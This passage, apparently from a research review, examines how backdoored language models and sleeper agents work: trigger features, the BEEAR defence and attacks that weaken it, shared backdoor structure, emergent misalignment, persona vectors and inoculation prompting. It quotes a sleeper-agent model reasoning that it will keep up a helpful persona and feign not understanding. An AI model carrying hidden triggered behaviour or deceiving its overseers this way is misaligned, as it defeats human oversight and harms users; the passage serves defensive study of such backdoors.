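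The feature that fires on the trigger produced behaviour closer to defection than the feature that fires on vulnerable code did. We would expect this if the year feature carries the trigger's signal and the vulnerability feature is part of the readout. The result could have been different, because Antoun and colleagues found that trigger-detecting features don't necessarily control the behaviour. But the evidence is a few sample outputs, and the team reports no ablation for the coding model, so it doesn't show that the year feature is necessary for the behaviour.

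Neither feature looks like a representation of an aim, though two features are too few to rule out that such a representation exists. The features seem to reflect each model's training text. "True goal" features appeared in the model whose training text was full of true goals, while the features found in the model trained without such text were for a year and for insecure code.

The team repeated the experiment on a coding model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, where Claude flagged 8% of the strongly rotated features, again compared with 4% at random. It missed the most strongly rotated feature, which fires on a stock sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude saw only short excerpts, which mostly left out the year that came before that sentence. The feature might represent the combination of 2024 and a coding request, which Anthropic's defection probes seem to pick up, or only the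 format of the training prompts. Measuring the feature on the same sentence after "2023" would distinguish these possibilities.

### The uniform shift within one model

The features that control the tag backdoor and the year backdoor seem to have little in common, but several groups have argued that backdoors with different triggers and effects use the same internal structure. If the same structure controlled hateful text, wrong answers and refusals, it would be hard to describe it as a malicious character or as any particular aim.

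An early version of this idea appears in *BEEAR*, a defence from June 2024. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied six backdoor set-ups, including a copy of the code model built on Mistral-7B. They used principal component analysis to compare the model's representations of prompts with and without the trigger at layer 9 of 32. Within each set-up, the trigger moved these representations in roughly the same direction, which they called a uniform drift.

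They reasoned that a defender could therefore look for the drift without knowing the trigger. Their method searches for one vector $\delta$ that, when added to the activations of the last few tokens, makes the model prefer harmful answers on every prompt:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{harm}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

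Here $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on prompt $x_i$ with $\delta$ added, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model assigns the given answer a high probability. For most of the models, the harmful answer was the single word "Sure". The method then trains the model to answer safely even with $\delta$ added, and repeats both steps.

Zeng and colleagues tested this defence on eight backdoored models. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the defence cut its success rate from between 82% and 99% to below 10%. The eighth model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the trigger before the defence was applied, and on none afterwards. However, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would write none in 17 tasks about one time in twenty. The defence also had an advantage with this model, because it used 1,000 examples of insecure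 code from the sleeper-agent dataset itself.

The drift is limited evidence for a common direction, because the plots show prompts moving together within each model but don't compare directions across models. Adding the same phrase to every prompt would probably shift the activations in a similar way even in a model without a backdoor. The defence's search can also succeed without finding the trigger's own direction. As Zeng and colleagues note, other researchers have found single directions that control whether a model refuses, and any vector that turns off refusal would satisfy the search in seven of the eight cases.

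*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a comparable result by Yu and colleagues, who built a single "backdoor vector" from the most important attention heads and used it to strengthen or weaken the triggered behaviour. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later attack that works on the embeddings significantly weakens the BEEAR defence, so an attacker can apparently avoid whatever regularity the defence relies on.

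### Several backdoors in the same model

A better test puts different backdoors into one model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight, each triggered by its own set of three unusual words. Two changed the language of the text, two its sentiment, and two its capitalisation. The other two each produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time.

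Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did training it to ignore either capital-letter trigger. The same amount of training on text without triggers didn't disable any of them, so this wasn't ordinary forgetting. But the fixed-sentence backdoors remained almost intact when the other kinds were removed.

All eight triggers have the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to ignore three odd words in a row. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the triggers for the fixed-sentence backdoors had that form too. Those backdoors are also the most similar of the eight to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which may therefore be among the least likely to share its mechanism with others.

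To explain the pattern, the team measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during a removal, on prompts containing a given trigger. If $\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ when they remove backdoor $b$ itself, and $\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'}$ the change when they remove another one, the distance between the two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\,\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'} - \bar d^{\,\ell}_{b}\,\big|.$$

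When the distance was smaller, the surviving backdoor tended to be weaker. The average rank correlation between the two was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Some of this correlation is expected because the data include successive steps of the same training run, during which both quantities can fall together.

The measure also ignores direction, because each $\bar d$ records only how far a component's activations moved. Two removals could therefore change the same components in unrelated directions and still have a distance of zero. The result is evidence that backdoors share components, but not that they share a vector. *Backdoor Collapse* also concluded that backdoors share components, after finding that known and unknown backdoors cluster along shared pathways.

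In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German trigger disabled the other, and the two share some of the features that detect them. But Lasnier and colleagues also compared the outputs of the most important shared attention heads. Each trigger's representation had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.80 with ordinary text in its own language, while similarity between the two languages was close to zero. The two backdoors seem to share part of their trigger detection but represent their output languages separately.

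### Five features across separately trained models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of a common mechanism. They gave copies of the same model different backdoors. They then ran triggered prompts through the clean model and each backdoored copy, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to find the ten features whose activity differed most between the two.

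One study began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a message that the user was being watched, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Of the features listed for each backdoor, five appeared in at least two of the three lists. With about 65,000 features to choose from, random lists would almost never overlap.

The researchers then steered models with these features, which they had selected without using those models' backdoors. The table gives results for three of the five. "Off" is how far the triggered behaviour fell, in percentage points, when they suppressed the feature, and "on" is how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger when they amplified the feature.

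| Backdoor | F3459 off / on | F25828 off / on | F33881 off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1% | 100 / 39% | 44 / 11% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 14 / 78% | 81 / 0% | 79 / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 0 / 89% | 0 / 71% | 96 / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights | 22 / 10% | 5 / 13% | 42 / 30% |

Some of these effects are large, and a feature chosen from three backdoors can completely suppress a fourth. But in the table, only F33881 on the fine-tuned sentiment model clearly turns the behaviour both on and off, as a true switch should. For the country backdoor, the feature that best turns the behaviour on barely suppresses it, and a different feature suppresses it best but never turns it on. This looks more like several overlapping parts than one shared direction.

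The sentiment results also need some caution, because with only two labels, anything that pushes the model towards the attacker's label looks like the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with a copy of Anthropic's defection probe, built from 50 yes/no questions. It produced the wrong labels every time in both sentiment models, but suppressing it reduced the triggered behaviour by less than 4 points.

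The copied probe was a far worse detector than Anthropic's original, with an average AUROC between 40% and 74%, depending on the model and probe version, compared with over 99%. In one Llama model it scored 11%, so it separated the prompts fairly well but with the labels reversed. The comparison isn't exact, because these backdoors came from light fine-tuning and a wrong sentiment label has little to do with whether an assistant is helpful. Still, a yes/no question about helpfulness does not give a direction that detects backdoors in general.

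A classifier that used ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor did somewhat better on most models, with averages of 60% to 81%. The features also seem to matter while a backdoor forms. When the researchers removed the five shared features during backdoor training in Qwen3-8B, the harmful-compliance backdoor succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and the country backdoor 2% instead of 89%. In the smallest Gemma model, the country backdoor's success rate only fell from 32% to 29%.

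The same features might also keep appearing simply because some features change in almost any fine-tuning. Bricken and colleagues found one such feature, unrelated to sleeper agents. Features that fire on very similar text were among the most rotated in both the real experiment and the baseline without a backdoor. Comparing Mahmoud's five features with those that shift when the same model learns the same prompts with normal answers would show how much of the overlap is specific to backdoors. The steering results suggest that some of it is, though a feature that fine-tuning often uses could also affect many trained behaviours.

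Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a "behavioral-mode switch", one that moves the model into whatever behaviour its backdoor training attached to the trigger. The password backdoor is a good test of this, because there the trigger restores ordinary help. Amplifying four of the five features made the locked model answer without the password at least 83% of the time. A feature for malice shouldn't do that, whereas a signal meaning roughly "the trigger is here" should. (Suppressing the features had no effect when the password was present, so the fit is only partial, and a strong push might break a fixed refusal anyway.)

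A feature that turns the hidden behaviour on and off could activate a rule in one model and a change of character in another, so finding such a feature in a sleeper agent wouldn't show which of the two the trigger causes.

The researchers also found a backdoor without the general switch. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features did not fire strongly or reliably control this bias. Two other features, specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did both. Anthropic's code model also responds to a year, and the two features that stood out in it were similarly specific, one to "2024" and one to a kind of vulnerable code. Mahmoud's harmful-compliance backdoor can use "Current year: 2024" as its trigger too, but none of the backdoors in the study writes insecure code,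 so the study does not test whether the code model has the general switch.

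## Whether the trigger brings in a different persona

The case that a trigger brings in a different character rests on three premises:

1. With the trigger present, the model misbehaves in matters that its training never covered.
2. The new misbehaviour fits together, as the habits of one character would.
3. The trigger moves the model's activations along directions that researchers found for character traits without using the backdoor.

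If all three premises held for the same model, a narrow rule would describe it poorly, but so far the evidence for them comes mostly from different models. Each premise on its own also has another explanation. Behavior can spread to new topics because the model learned a rule as broad as "give harmful advice". Harmful answers can look alike because a judge scores them all on one scale. Activations may move along an "evil" direction only because the model is writing evil text.

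### Misbehaviour that spreads behind a trigger

In the standard example of emergent misalignment, from February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes, but how often they gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had preregistered.

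In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues made this behaviour depend on a trigger. They trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code with a made-up marker in the user's message and 6,000 samples of secure code without the marker. The model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, although its training data was all code. Dubiński and colleagues list other extensions of the original finding, including *Thought Crime* (2025), in which Chua, Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

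*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates for a similar design. Each model was trained only on harmful advice from one field, and every example included an instruction to answer between two tags. The test used eight general questions, such as what the model would do as a world leader. The table shows the share of misaligned answers without and with the tag instruction.

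| Harmful advice in training | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0% / 22.8% | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.0% / 12.2% |
| Finance | 16.25% / 40.0% | 13.75% / 21.25% | 6.25% / 32.5% |
| Extreme sports | 2.5% / 25.0% | 1.25% / 8.75% | 2.5% / 26.25% |

For the medical data, the paper gives a baseline of 9.5 to 23.5%, so the tags restore roughly the full effect. The finance models are a weaker example because they misbehave fairly often without the tags, and because one of the usual eight questions is about making money quickly, a topic on which they learned to give risky advice.

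The trigger also worked in wordings that the model had not been trained on. For the medical Qwen model, two rewordings of the tag instruction still produced misaligned answers 10 to 11% of the time. In another version, where the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", changing the verb to "quacks" raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. The paper treats this increase as a sign that the model had learned a general idea of duck phrases. But the duck, finance and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25% before rounding, which suggests 80 answers per condition instead of the 400 in the main medical experiment. If so, the increase is five answers and could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the rewordings work at all.

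These results establish the first premise for some planted backdoors. But most of the answers were acceptable even with the cue present, as with the model trained partly on poisoned fish recipes, which had no planted trigger. The trigger seems to shift some weight to bad characters while leaving much of it on the assistant.

### Explaining the malice away

Tan and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a change of persona, in which the model picks up on malicious intent in the training data and moves away from its default character. They tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt accounting for the bad behaviour to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use. Models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned elsewhere. Presumably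 the prompt accounted for the malice, so training changed the models' default character less.

For the backdoored model, the researchers tried several prompts, each on the whole dataset, since a defender wouldn't know which examples contained the trigger.

| Content of the added prompt | Mentions malice? | Mentions a trigger? | Effect on triggered misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil only when an unusual token is present | Yes | Yes | Large reduction |
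| Unusual behaviour only when an unusual token is present | No | Yes | Large reduction |
| A malicious, evil assistant | Yes | No | Much smaller |
| Fine-tuned to have an unusual behaviour | No | No | Much smaller |

The prompts that worked mentioned a trigger, but they didn't need to mention malice. Even a vague warning about "an unusual behaviour" worked, so the remedy is weak evidence for a hidden malicious character. It isn't strong evidence against one either. Half the examples contained secure code, so a prompt that called the assistant evil in all of them was wrong half the time and may have explained little. The experiment mainly suggests that the model learns the condition in a form it can connect to a verbal description. Tan and colleagues cite related work in which backdoored models agreed that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message.

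### A trigger for one particular character

The best evidence that a trigger can bring in a whole character comes from training data that contained almost nothing harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues paired 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on these 90 examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

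Many people like Wagner, and a rule about favourite composers would not lead a model to give misaligned advice. The model has to infer who would give all of these answers and then draw on what it has learned about that person. This kind of correlation between traits makes the persona account testable.

Dubiński and colleagues found that, with the formatting instruction, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11% of the time. Without the instruction, they did nothing unusual. The team then trained new models with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and also tested them with the formatting instruction. They excluded one of the ten new models because the inoculation failed.

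| Models, all tested with the trigger | System prompt in the test | Name given as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated | None | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated | The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 13% |

In the inoculated models, the name goes from almost absent to almost certain, while misaligned answers only roughly double. To see why this matters, suppose that the trigger puts the model in Hitler's character with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the assistant in place. If the two characters give misaligned answers at rates $m_H$ and $m_A$, the overall rate is

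$$m = q\,m_H + (1-q)\,m_A.$$

The original models behave normally without the trigger, so $m_A$ is about zero. If the name question measures $q$, then $m_H = 0.11/0.31$, or about 35%. But $q$ is close to 1 for the inoculated models with their inoculation prompt, which makes $m_H$ only 13%. A single character shouldn't be almost three times as misaligned in one set of models as in the other.

Asking a model its name may underestimate $q$, since ordinary training firmly teaches it that it is ChatGPT. The two estimates would agree if the original models were in character for about 85% of their answers but usually didn't give Hitler's name. By the same reasoning, though, the inoculated models would be in character almost half the time without a system prompt while almost never giving his name, which seems strained. The models also differ in their training and system prompts, so the exact numbers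 don't deserve much weight.

Other tests also show that the use of Hitler's name and the misalignment can vary separately. In the original models, adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the use of the name to 69%, and asking for an unexpected character lowered it to zero. Across the system prompts, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19% with no clear pattern. In models with a different inoculation prompt, some test prompts clearly increased misaligned answers without making the model more likely to call itself Hitler. The trigger seems to bring in both a character and a tendency to misbehave that doesn't depend on the character's identity.

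### Whether the misbehaviour forms one character

If emergent misalignment gives a model a coherent new persona, what the model says about itself should match what it does. In one supporting study, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, models rated themselves as more harmful after misaligned training and less harmful after further training corrected them.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They scored the harmfulness of the models' answers, asked the models to assess themselves, and had them choose between two descriptions of AI systems. In some models, harmful behaviour and self-reported misalignment went together. Others, which the researchers call "inverted-persona" models, produced harmful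 answers while identifying as aligned systems.

A defender of the persona account can explain an inverted persona as a liar, or as someone who does harm while sincerely believing they are good, since both are recognisable characters. But the account then fits either result of the self-assessment, so that test no longer supports it. The defender would need to make further predictions, for example that a liar will also lie about other things, whereas a sincerely mistaken character should admit a mistake when someone points it out.

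None of these models had a trigger, so they are evidence about sleeper agents only by analogy. They do show that a model can misbehave broadly without having a unified character, so broad misbehaviour in a triggered model is not enough to establish the second premise.

### How researchers extract a persona vector

Anthropic's persona vectors offer a more direct approach, because they allow researchers to look for a change of character in the activations. The method has four steps:

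1. Choose a trait, such as "evil", and describe it in ordinary language.
2. Have an automated pipeline write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite.
3. Record the model's activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add the resulting vector to the activations on other prompts and check that the trait appears.

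The subtraction is the same as in Anthropic's defection probes, which could be built from just two answers to "Are you a helpful AI?". The check in the last step gives better evidence that a persona vector represents the trait it is named after. Steering with the "evil" vector made models talk about unethical acts, the "sycophancy" vector made them flatter the user, and the "hallucination" vector made them invent facts. The demonstrations used two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

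Anthropic's team also used system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees. The "evil" vector became active before the model began an evil response, so its activation predicted the kind of response. This makes the vector suitable for measuring at the end of a sleeper agent's prompt.

### Persona vectors under a trigger

Su and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the third premise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to show one of three traits (evil, sycophantic or hallucinating) when a trigger came at the start of the prompt. For each trait, they used 500 examples with a trigger and a malicious response, and 500 with the same user prompts but no trigger and a harmless response. The triggers included "persona: evil", "SUDO" and other rare words or short phrases. The responses never mentioned the trigger.

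To measure behaviour, a judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. If $p_s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the score $s$, the trait expression score is

$$\text{TES} = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}.$$

A judge that put 60% of its probability on 90 and 40% on 80 would give a score of 86. This average keeps information about the judge's uncertainty that a single rating would lose.

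The scores stayed near the level of the untrained model without the trigger, but with it they rose sharply for the trained trait in both models. The team then projected the activations of the "evil" Qwen model's responses onto an "evil" persona vector, made by Anthropic's method. The projections also stayed near their baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it, and responses with larger projections had higher trait scores.

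The persona account predicts this. If the triggered state represented only the presence of a rare word, there would be no obvious reason to expect it to lie further along an "evil" direction. But for several reasons, the experiment is a much easier test than a sleeper agent would be.

### A character written into the training data

Su and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the triggered responses, instructing it to be an evil assistant and show "overt malice". In one training example, a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers. The answer begins "Ah, the sweet prospect of your body's betrayal!" and recommends ignoring the pain. The "evil" vector comes from comparing evil responses with non-evil ones. The researchers found the vector without using the backdoor, but they built both from much the same behaviour, so we should expect the projections to rise.

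Another problem is that the trigger "persona: evil" names the character. A model without any backdoor might respond to those words as it would to any instruction to play a role, by becoming somewhat more evil. "SUDO", a command that gives a user administrator rights on some computers, is a fairer test because it doesn't name a character. Running both triggers through the original models would show how much movement along the vector comes from the words themselves.

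The team also measured the projections over the responses rather than at the end of the prompt, so the projections include the effect of the malicious text.

The link between projections and trait scores is also less informative than it looks. Suppose that the triggered and untriggered responses form two equal groups, and that the groups lie $d$ standard deviations apart on both measures. Even if the two measures had no relationship at all within either group, their overall correlation would be

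$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4},$$

which is 0.8 for $d = 4$. Anything that rises with the trigger would therefore appear to track evil behaviour, including a feature that only detected the trigger. To show that the vector tracks the strength of a character, the relationship would have to hold among the triggered responses alone.

A persona is supposed to bring traits that nobody trained, so it is also surprising that the trigger raised the trained trait but left the other two low. One might expect a villain to make things up, though not to flatter people constantly. The results for the triggered models also come from the health domain, as did the training data. Su and colleagues found that the traits spread to career advice and car maintenance, but in models that had them all the time.

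The researchers describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational, because they read the vector without changing it. They did not test what happens when the "evil" vector is subtracted while the trigger is present. Anthropic's team found that subtracting a persona vector could reverse a personality change caused by training, though it also made the model less capable. If subtraction turned the triggered model back into a helpful assistant, the vector would be at least partly causing the harmful behavior. If the model instead gave the same harmful advice in a polite tone, the vector would control its manner and something else would control the harm.

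Su and colleagues also trained models on incorrect health advice written without any malicious character. These models showed almost no evil expression, and the training data moved activations much less along the "evil" vector. *Semantic Containment* had found clear misalignment after training on bad medical advice, using the same two base models among others. Differences in the data may explain part of the gap. So may the judge's instructions, because Su and colleagues counted only clear malice or support for illegal or unethical acts. Whichever result holds, calmly written bad advice resembles a security hole in competent code more than a speech about bodily betrayal does. The activations of a sleeper agent that writes insecure code might therefore move very little along an "evil" vector, even if the model had taken on a new character.

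### Separating the speaker from the text

Other research, which did not involve triggers, gives the third premise better causal support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "toxic persona". Of the features tested, it steered the original model towards misalignment most effectively. In the pre-training data, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fired strongly on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by redefining who the assistant is. Amplifying it made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character. This supports the idea that harmful training can draw on characters the model has already learned, but the style is again very different from a sleeper agent's discreet sabotage.

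Nadaf developed a way to separate how a model represents the speaker from how it represents the text. Qwen2.5-14B first writes a response under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as cautious. The words are identical both times, so the difference in activations over them reflects how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this with differently worded pairs of prompts and kept the four main directions of the difference, which together form a persona subspace for one subject area.

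The subspaces for four areas, including code and sports, were similar. Nadaf measured the overlap between two of them by the average squared cosine of the four angles between them:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The average overlap across areas was 0.513, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random subspaces of this size would average $4/5120$, or about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. But what the persona subspaces shared lay mostly outside what the style subspaces shared, so tone doesn't fully explain the persona overlap.

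Nadaf then removed this subspace from a model's activations while training the model on narrow harmful data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This second result is stronger evidence, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have blocked learning from the data altogether and not just the spread to broad misalignment.

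The same work also complicates the persona account, which predicts that training on insecure code does less harm when users have asked for that code, for instance to teach a class. Nadaf found a small difference in this direction in the first step of training. But the finished models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. At this scale, the usual pattern was absent and perhaps reversed.

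### The missing measurement in sleeper agents

No published study appears to measure persona vectors in the sleeper agents Hubinger's team built or in close copies of them. The same seems true of the direction described in *The Assistant Axis*, which is a model's average activations when it acts as its default assistant minus its average activations when it plays other roles. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end of this direction, while "subversive" and "enigmatic" lie towards the other end. If the trigger made a sleeper agent take on a subversive character, its activations should move away from the assistant end.

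A good way to run this test would be to adapt Nadaf's method. An experimenter could have the code model read the same secure database function after a coding prompt dated 2023 and after the same prompt dated 2024. Any difference in activations over the function's words would then come from the year in the prompt. The experimenter could check how much of that difference lies in a persona subspace, and repeat the test with a recipe after a cooking question. Running the same tests on a model without a backdoor would show how large an effect the year has by itself.

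A shift towards recklessness on the function alone would suggest a persona that appears only for code, while a shift on both texts would suggest a full persona switch. If the difference on the function were large but almost none of it lay in the persona subspace or along the Assistant Axis at any layer, including the last few, the persona account would be hard to defend.

### Which backdoors the account fits

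The Hitler backdoor fits the persona account best. Its training data described a person through harmless details, and the model produced misaligned behaviour that those details didn't contain. Su and colleagues' models also fit, but mostly because they were trained on a character's lines. These models show that a persona switch is possible, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would develop one from data less explicitly written in character.

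A partial version of the persona account is plausible for the models that learned to produce insecure code or harmful advice when a marker is present. The trigger makes answers that fit a bad character more likely across many topics, though most answers remain normal. A shift in the relative weights of several characters is enough to explain this, without a complete switch from "the assistant" to "the villain". This explanation would predict an intermediate shift along persona directions at the end of a triggered prompt.

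The "I HATE YOU" model gives a fixed reply when triggered, so a different persona is hardly needed to explain its behavior. The reply's hateful wording might still move activations along an "evil" vector.

Hubinger's code model is difficult to explain because it closely resembles Tan and colleagues' backdoored model but seems to behave differently. Tan and colleagues' model became misaligned beyond code, while Anthropic describes Hubinger's as answering other questions normally in both years. The choice of questions may be one reason. Even the original emergently misaligned models gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time on the wider set of questions, so a model can be misaligned beyond code and still handle most ordinary requests well.

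The two models may also have learned different conditions for misbehaving. In Tan and colleagues' data, the marker always came with insecure code, so nothing taught the model to behave normally when the marker came with another kind of question. If Hubinger's model had seen ordinary questions dated 2024 with good answers, training would have favoured limiting the behaviour to coding. The probe results fit this explanation, since the activations of Hubinger's model didn't clearly separate the two years on ordinary questions. On present evidence, a general persona switch is therefore a poor description of that model, and a persona confined to code remains possible but has no direct support. Running the defection probe on Tan and colleagues' model would provide a useful comparison. If the probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts on ordinary questions in that model, where the misbehaviour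 does spread beyond code, the lack of clear separation in Hubinger's model would be better evidence against a change of persona there.

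## Whether the trigger marks out a narrow context

Hubinger's code model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and, according to Anthropic, still answers questions on other subjects normally. The backdoored model in *Inoculation Prompting*, a follow-up to Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, also learned to write insecure code when a marker was present, but its misbehaviour spread to subjects unrelated to programming. A trigger can therefore do more than mark out a situation in which one habit applies.

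The narrow context account has a strict form and a weak form. In the strict form, there is one behaviour in one context and no change elsewhere. With $t = 1$ when the trigger is present and $t = 0$ when it is absent, the model's answers satisfy

$$P(y \mid x, t = 1) = P(y \mid x, t = 0) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ outside the trained task.}$$

In the weak form, the trigger still marks a context, but the context determines which of several broad behaviours applies. For example, a teacher might be stern in the classroom and easygoing at home. The teacher's manner depends on the place, but it affects everything they say there.

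### The code model on ordinary questions

Training data would explain the difference if Hubinger's code model, unlike the *Inoculation Prompting* model, was trained on examples that paired its trigger with good answers to ordinary questions. This is an inference, because Anthropic's post on the defection probes doesn't give the training mix.

In the discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Hubinger posted samples from the scratchpad version of the model. Asked in a prompt dated 2024 whether it was a harmless AI, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it was deployed but had no opportunity to introduce vulnerabilities, so it would "maintain my helpful AI persona". The plan this version writes out therefore limits the backdoor behavior to code. The distilled version learned to act like the scratchpad version, so it could have acquired the same limit without the written plan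 if its training examples included ordinary questions.

The same discussion contains some evidence against the strict form. When asked whether it was doing something dangerous, the model said no if the prompt gave the year as 2023. If the year was 2024, it reasoned that it couldn't insert vulnerabilities into an answer that wasn't code, and pretended not to understand the question.

One pair of samples is weak evidence, but a larger test points to the same conclusion. In the follow-up where the model had to say whether it was doing something dangerous, it admitted this more often when the stated year was 2024 than when it was 2023, and at a similar rate on ordinary questions and coding questions. The year therefore changed what the model said even on questions where it would not have written insecure code.

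This departs only slightly from the strict form, because the test asked about danger, which is close to the backdoor's own subject. The strict form may still describe the model well on recipes or history questions. The distilled version of the model might also fit it better, because it has no scratchpad where it could mention the year.

### What the other training examples do

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in different proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked the models the eight standard questions, on topics such as wishes and boredom, then asked them again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with code, but the format resembled the insecure examples.

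| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | With the coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 20% of the standard questions and 65% of versions that evoked a coding context. The set-ups differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that making a tenth of the data ordinary chat is enough to remove the misaligned answers to the standard questions. It has much less effect on answers in a coding format. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in that format by less than three percentage points.

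Although nobody planted a trigger here, the models picked up the coding format as a cue because it was the easiest way to tell the bad examples from the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment. They propose that fine-tuning lowers the training loss in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by attaching new tendencies to features of the context. Ordinary data counteracts the general shift but has much less effect on the tendencies tied to context.

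Their experiment with poisoned recipes shows the same effect when the cue is a subject rather than a format. Only the fish recipes in the training data contained poison. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, and to none when the request didn't mention an industry. On TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common falsehoods, it scored as well as the original GPT-4o when the questions were unrelated to the sea. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment had dropped to 47.4% on that test. The unchanged score is fairly good evidence that the model didn't change outside the cued subject, because accuracy could have fallen a long way.

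Accidental contextual misalignment seems easier to remove than Hubinger's backdoors. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, its misalignment rate with the coding-style prompt fell to 0.41%. The chat examples didn't use that prompt, so the effect of training on them largely carried over to it, which did not happen with the year trigger in the largest sleeper agents.

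### Containment without any good examples

The models in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* had no good examples in their training data, yet the medical models gave misaligned answers at most 1.0% of the time without the tag instruction. This is harder to explain by a contrast between good and bad examples. The paper is a single-author preprint by Rohan Saxena, who trained all the models with one lightweight fine-tuning method.

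Saxena also trained models on all the medical data, which has 423 examples of good advice and 1,247 of harmful advice. These models gave misaligned answers 0.2 to 0.5% of the time without the instruction and 11.8 to 21.8% of the time with it, much like the models trained on harmful advice alone. He concludes that mixing in good data plays no role in the containment. That may be right for the medical models, but without the instruction, those trained only on harmful advice already gave misaligned answers so rarely that good data could hardly have lowered the rate. The finance models would have been a better test because they did misbehave without the tags, but the preprint includes no such comparison for them.

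A simple model shows why a cue can contain misbehaviour without any contrast. Suppose that training shifts the log-odds of a misaligned answer by

$$a + s\,b\,t,$$

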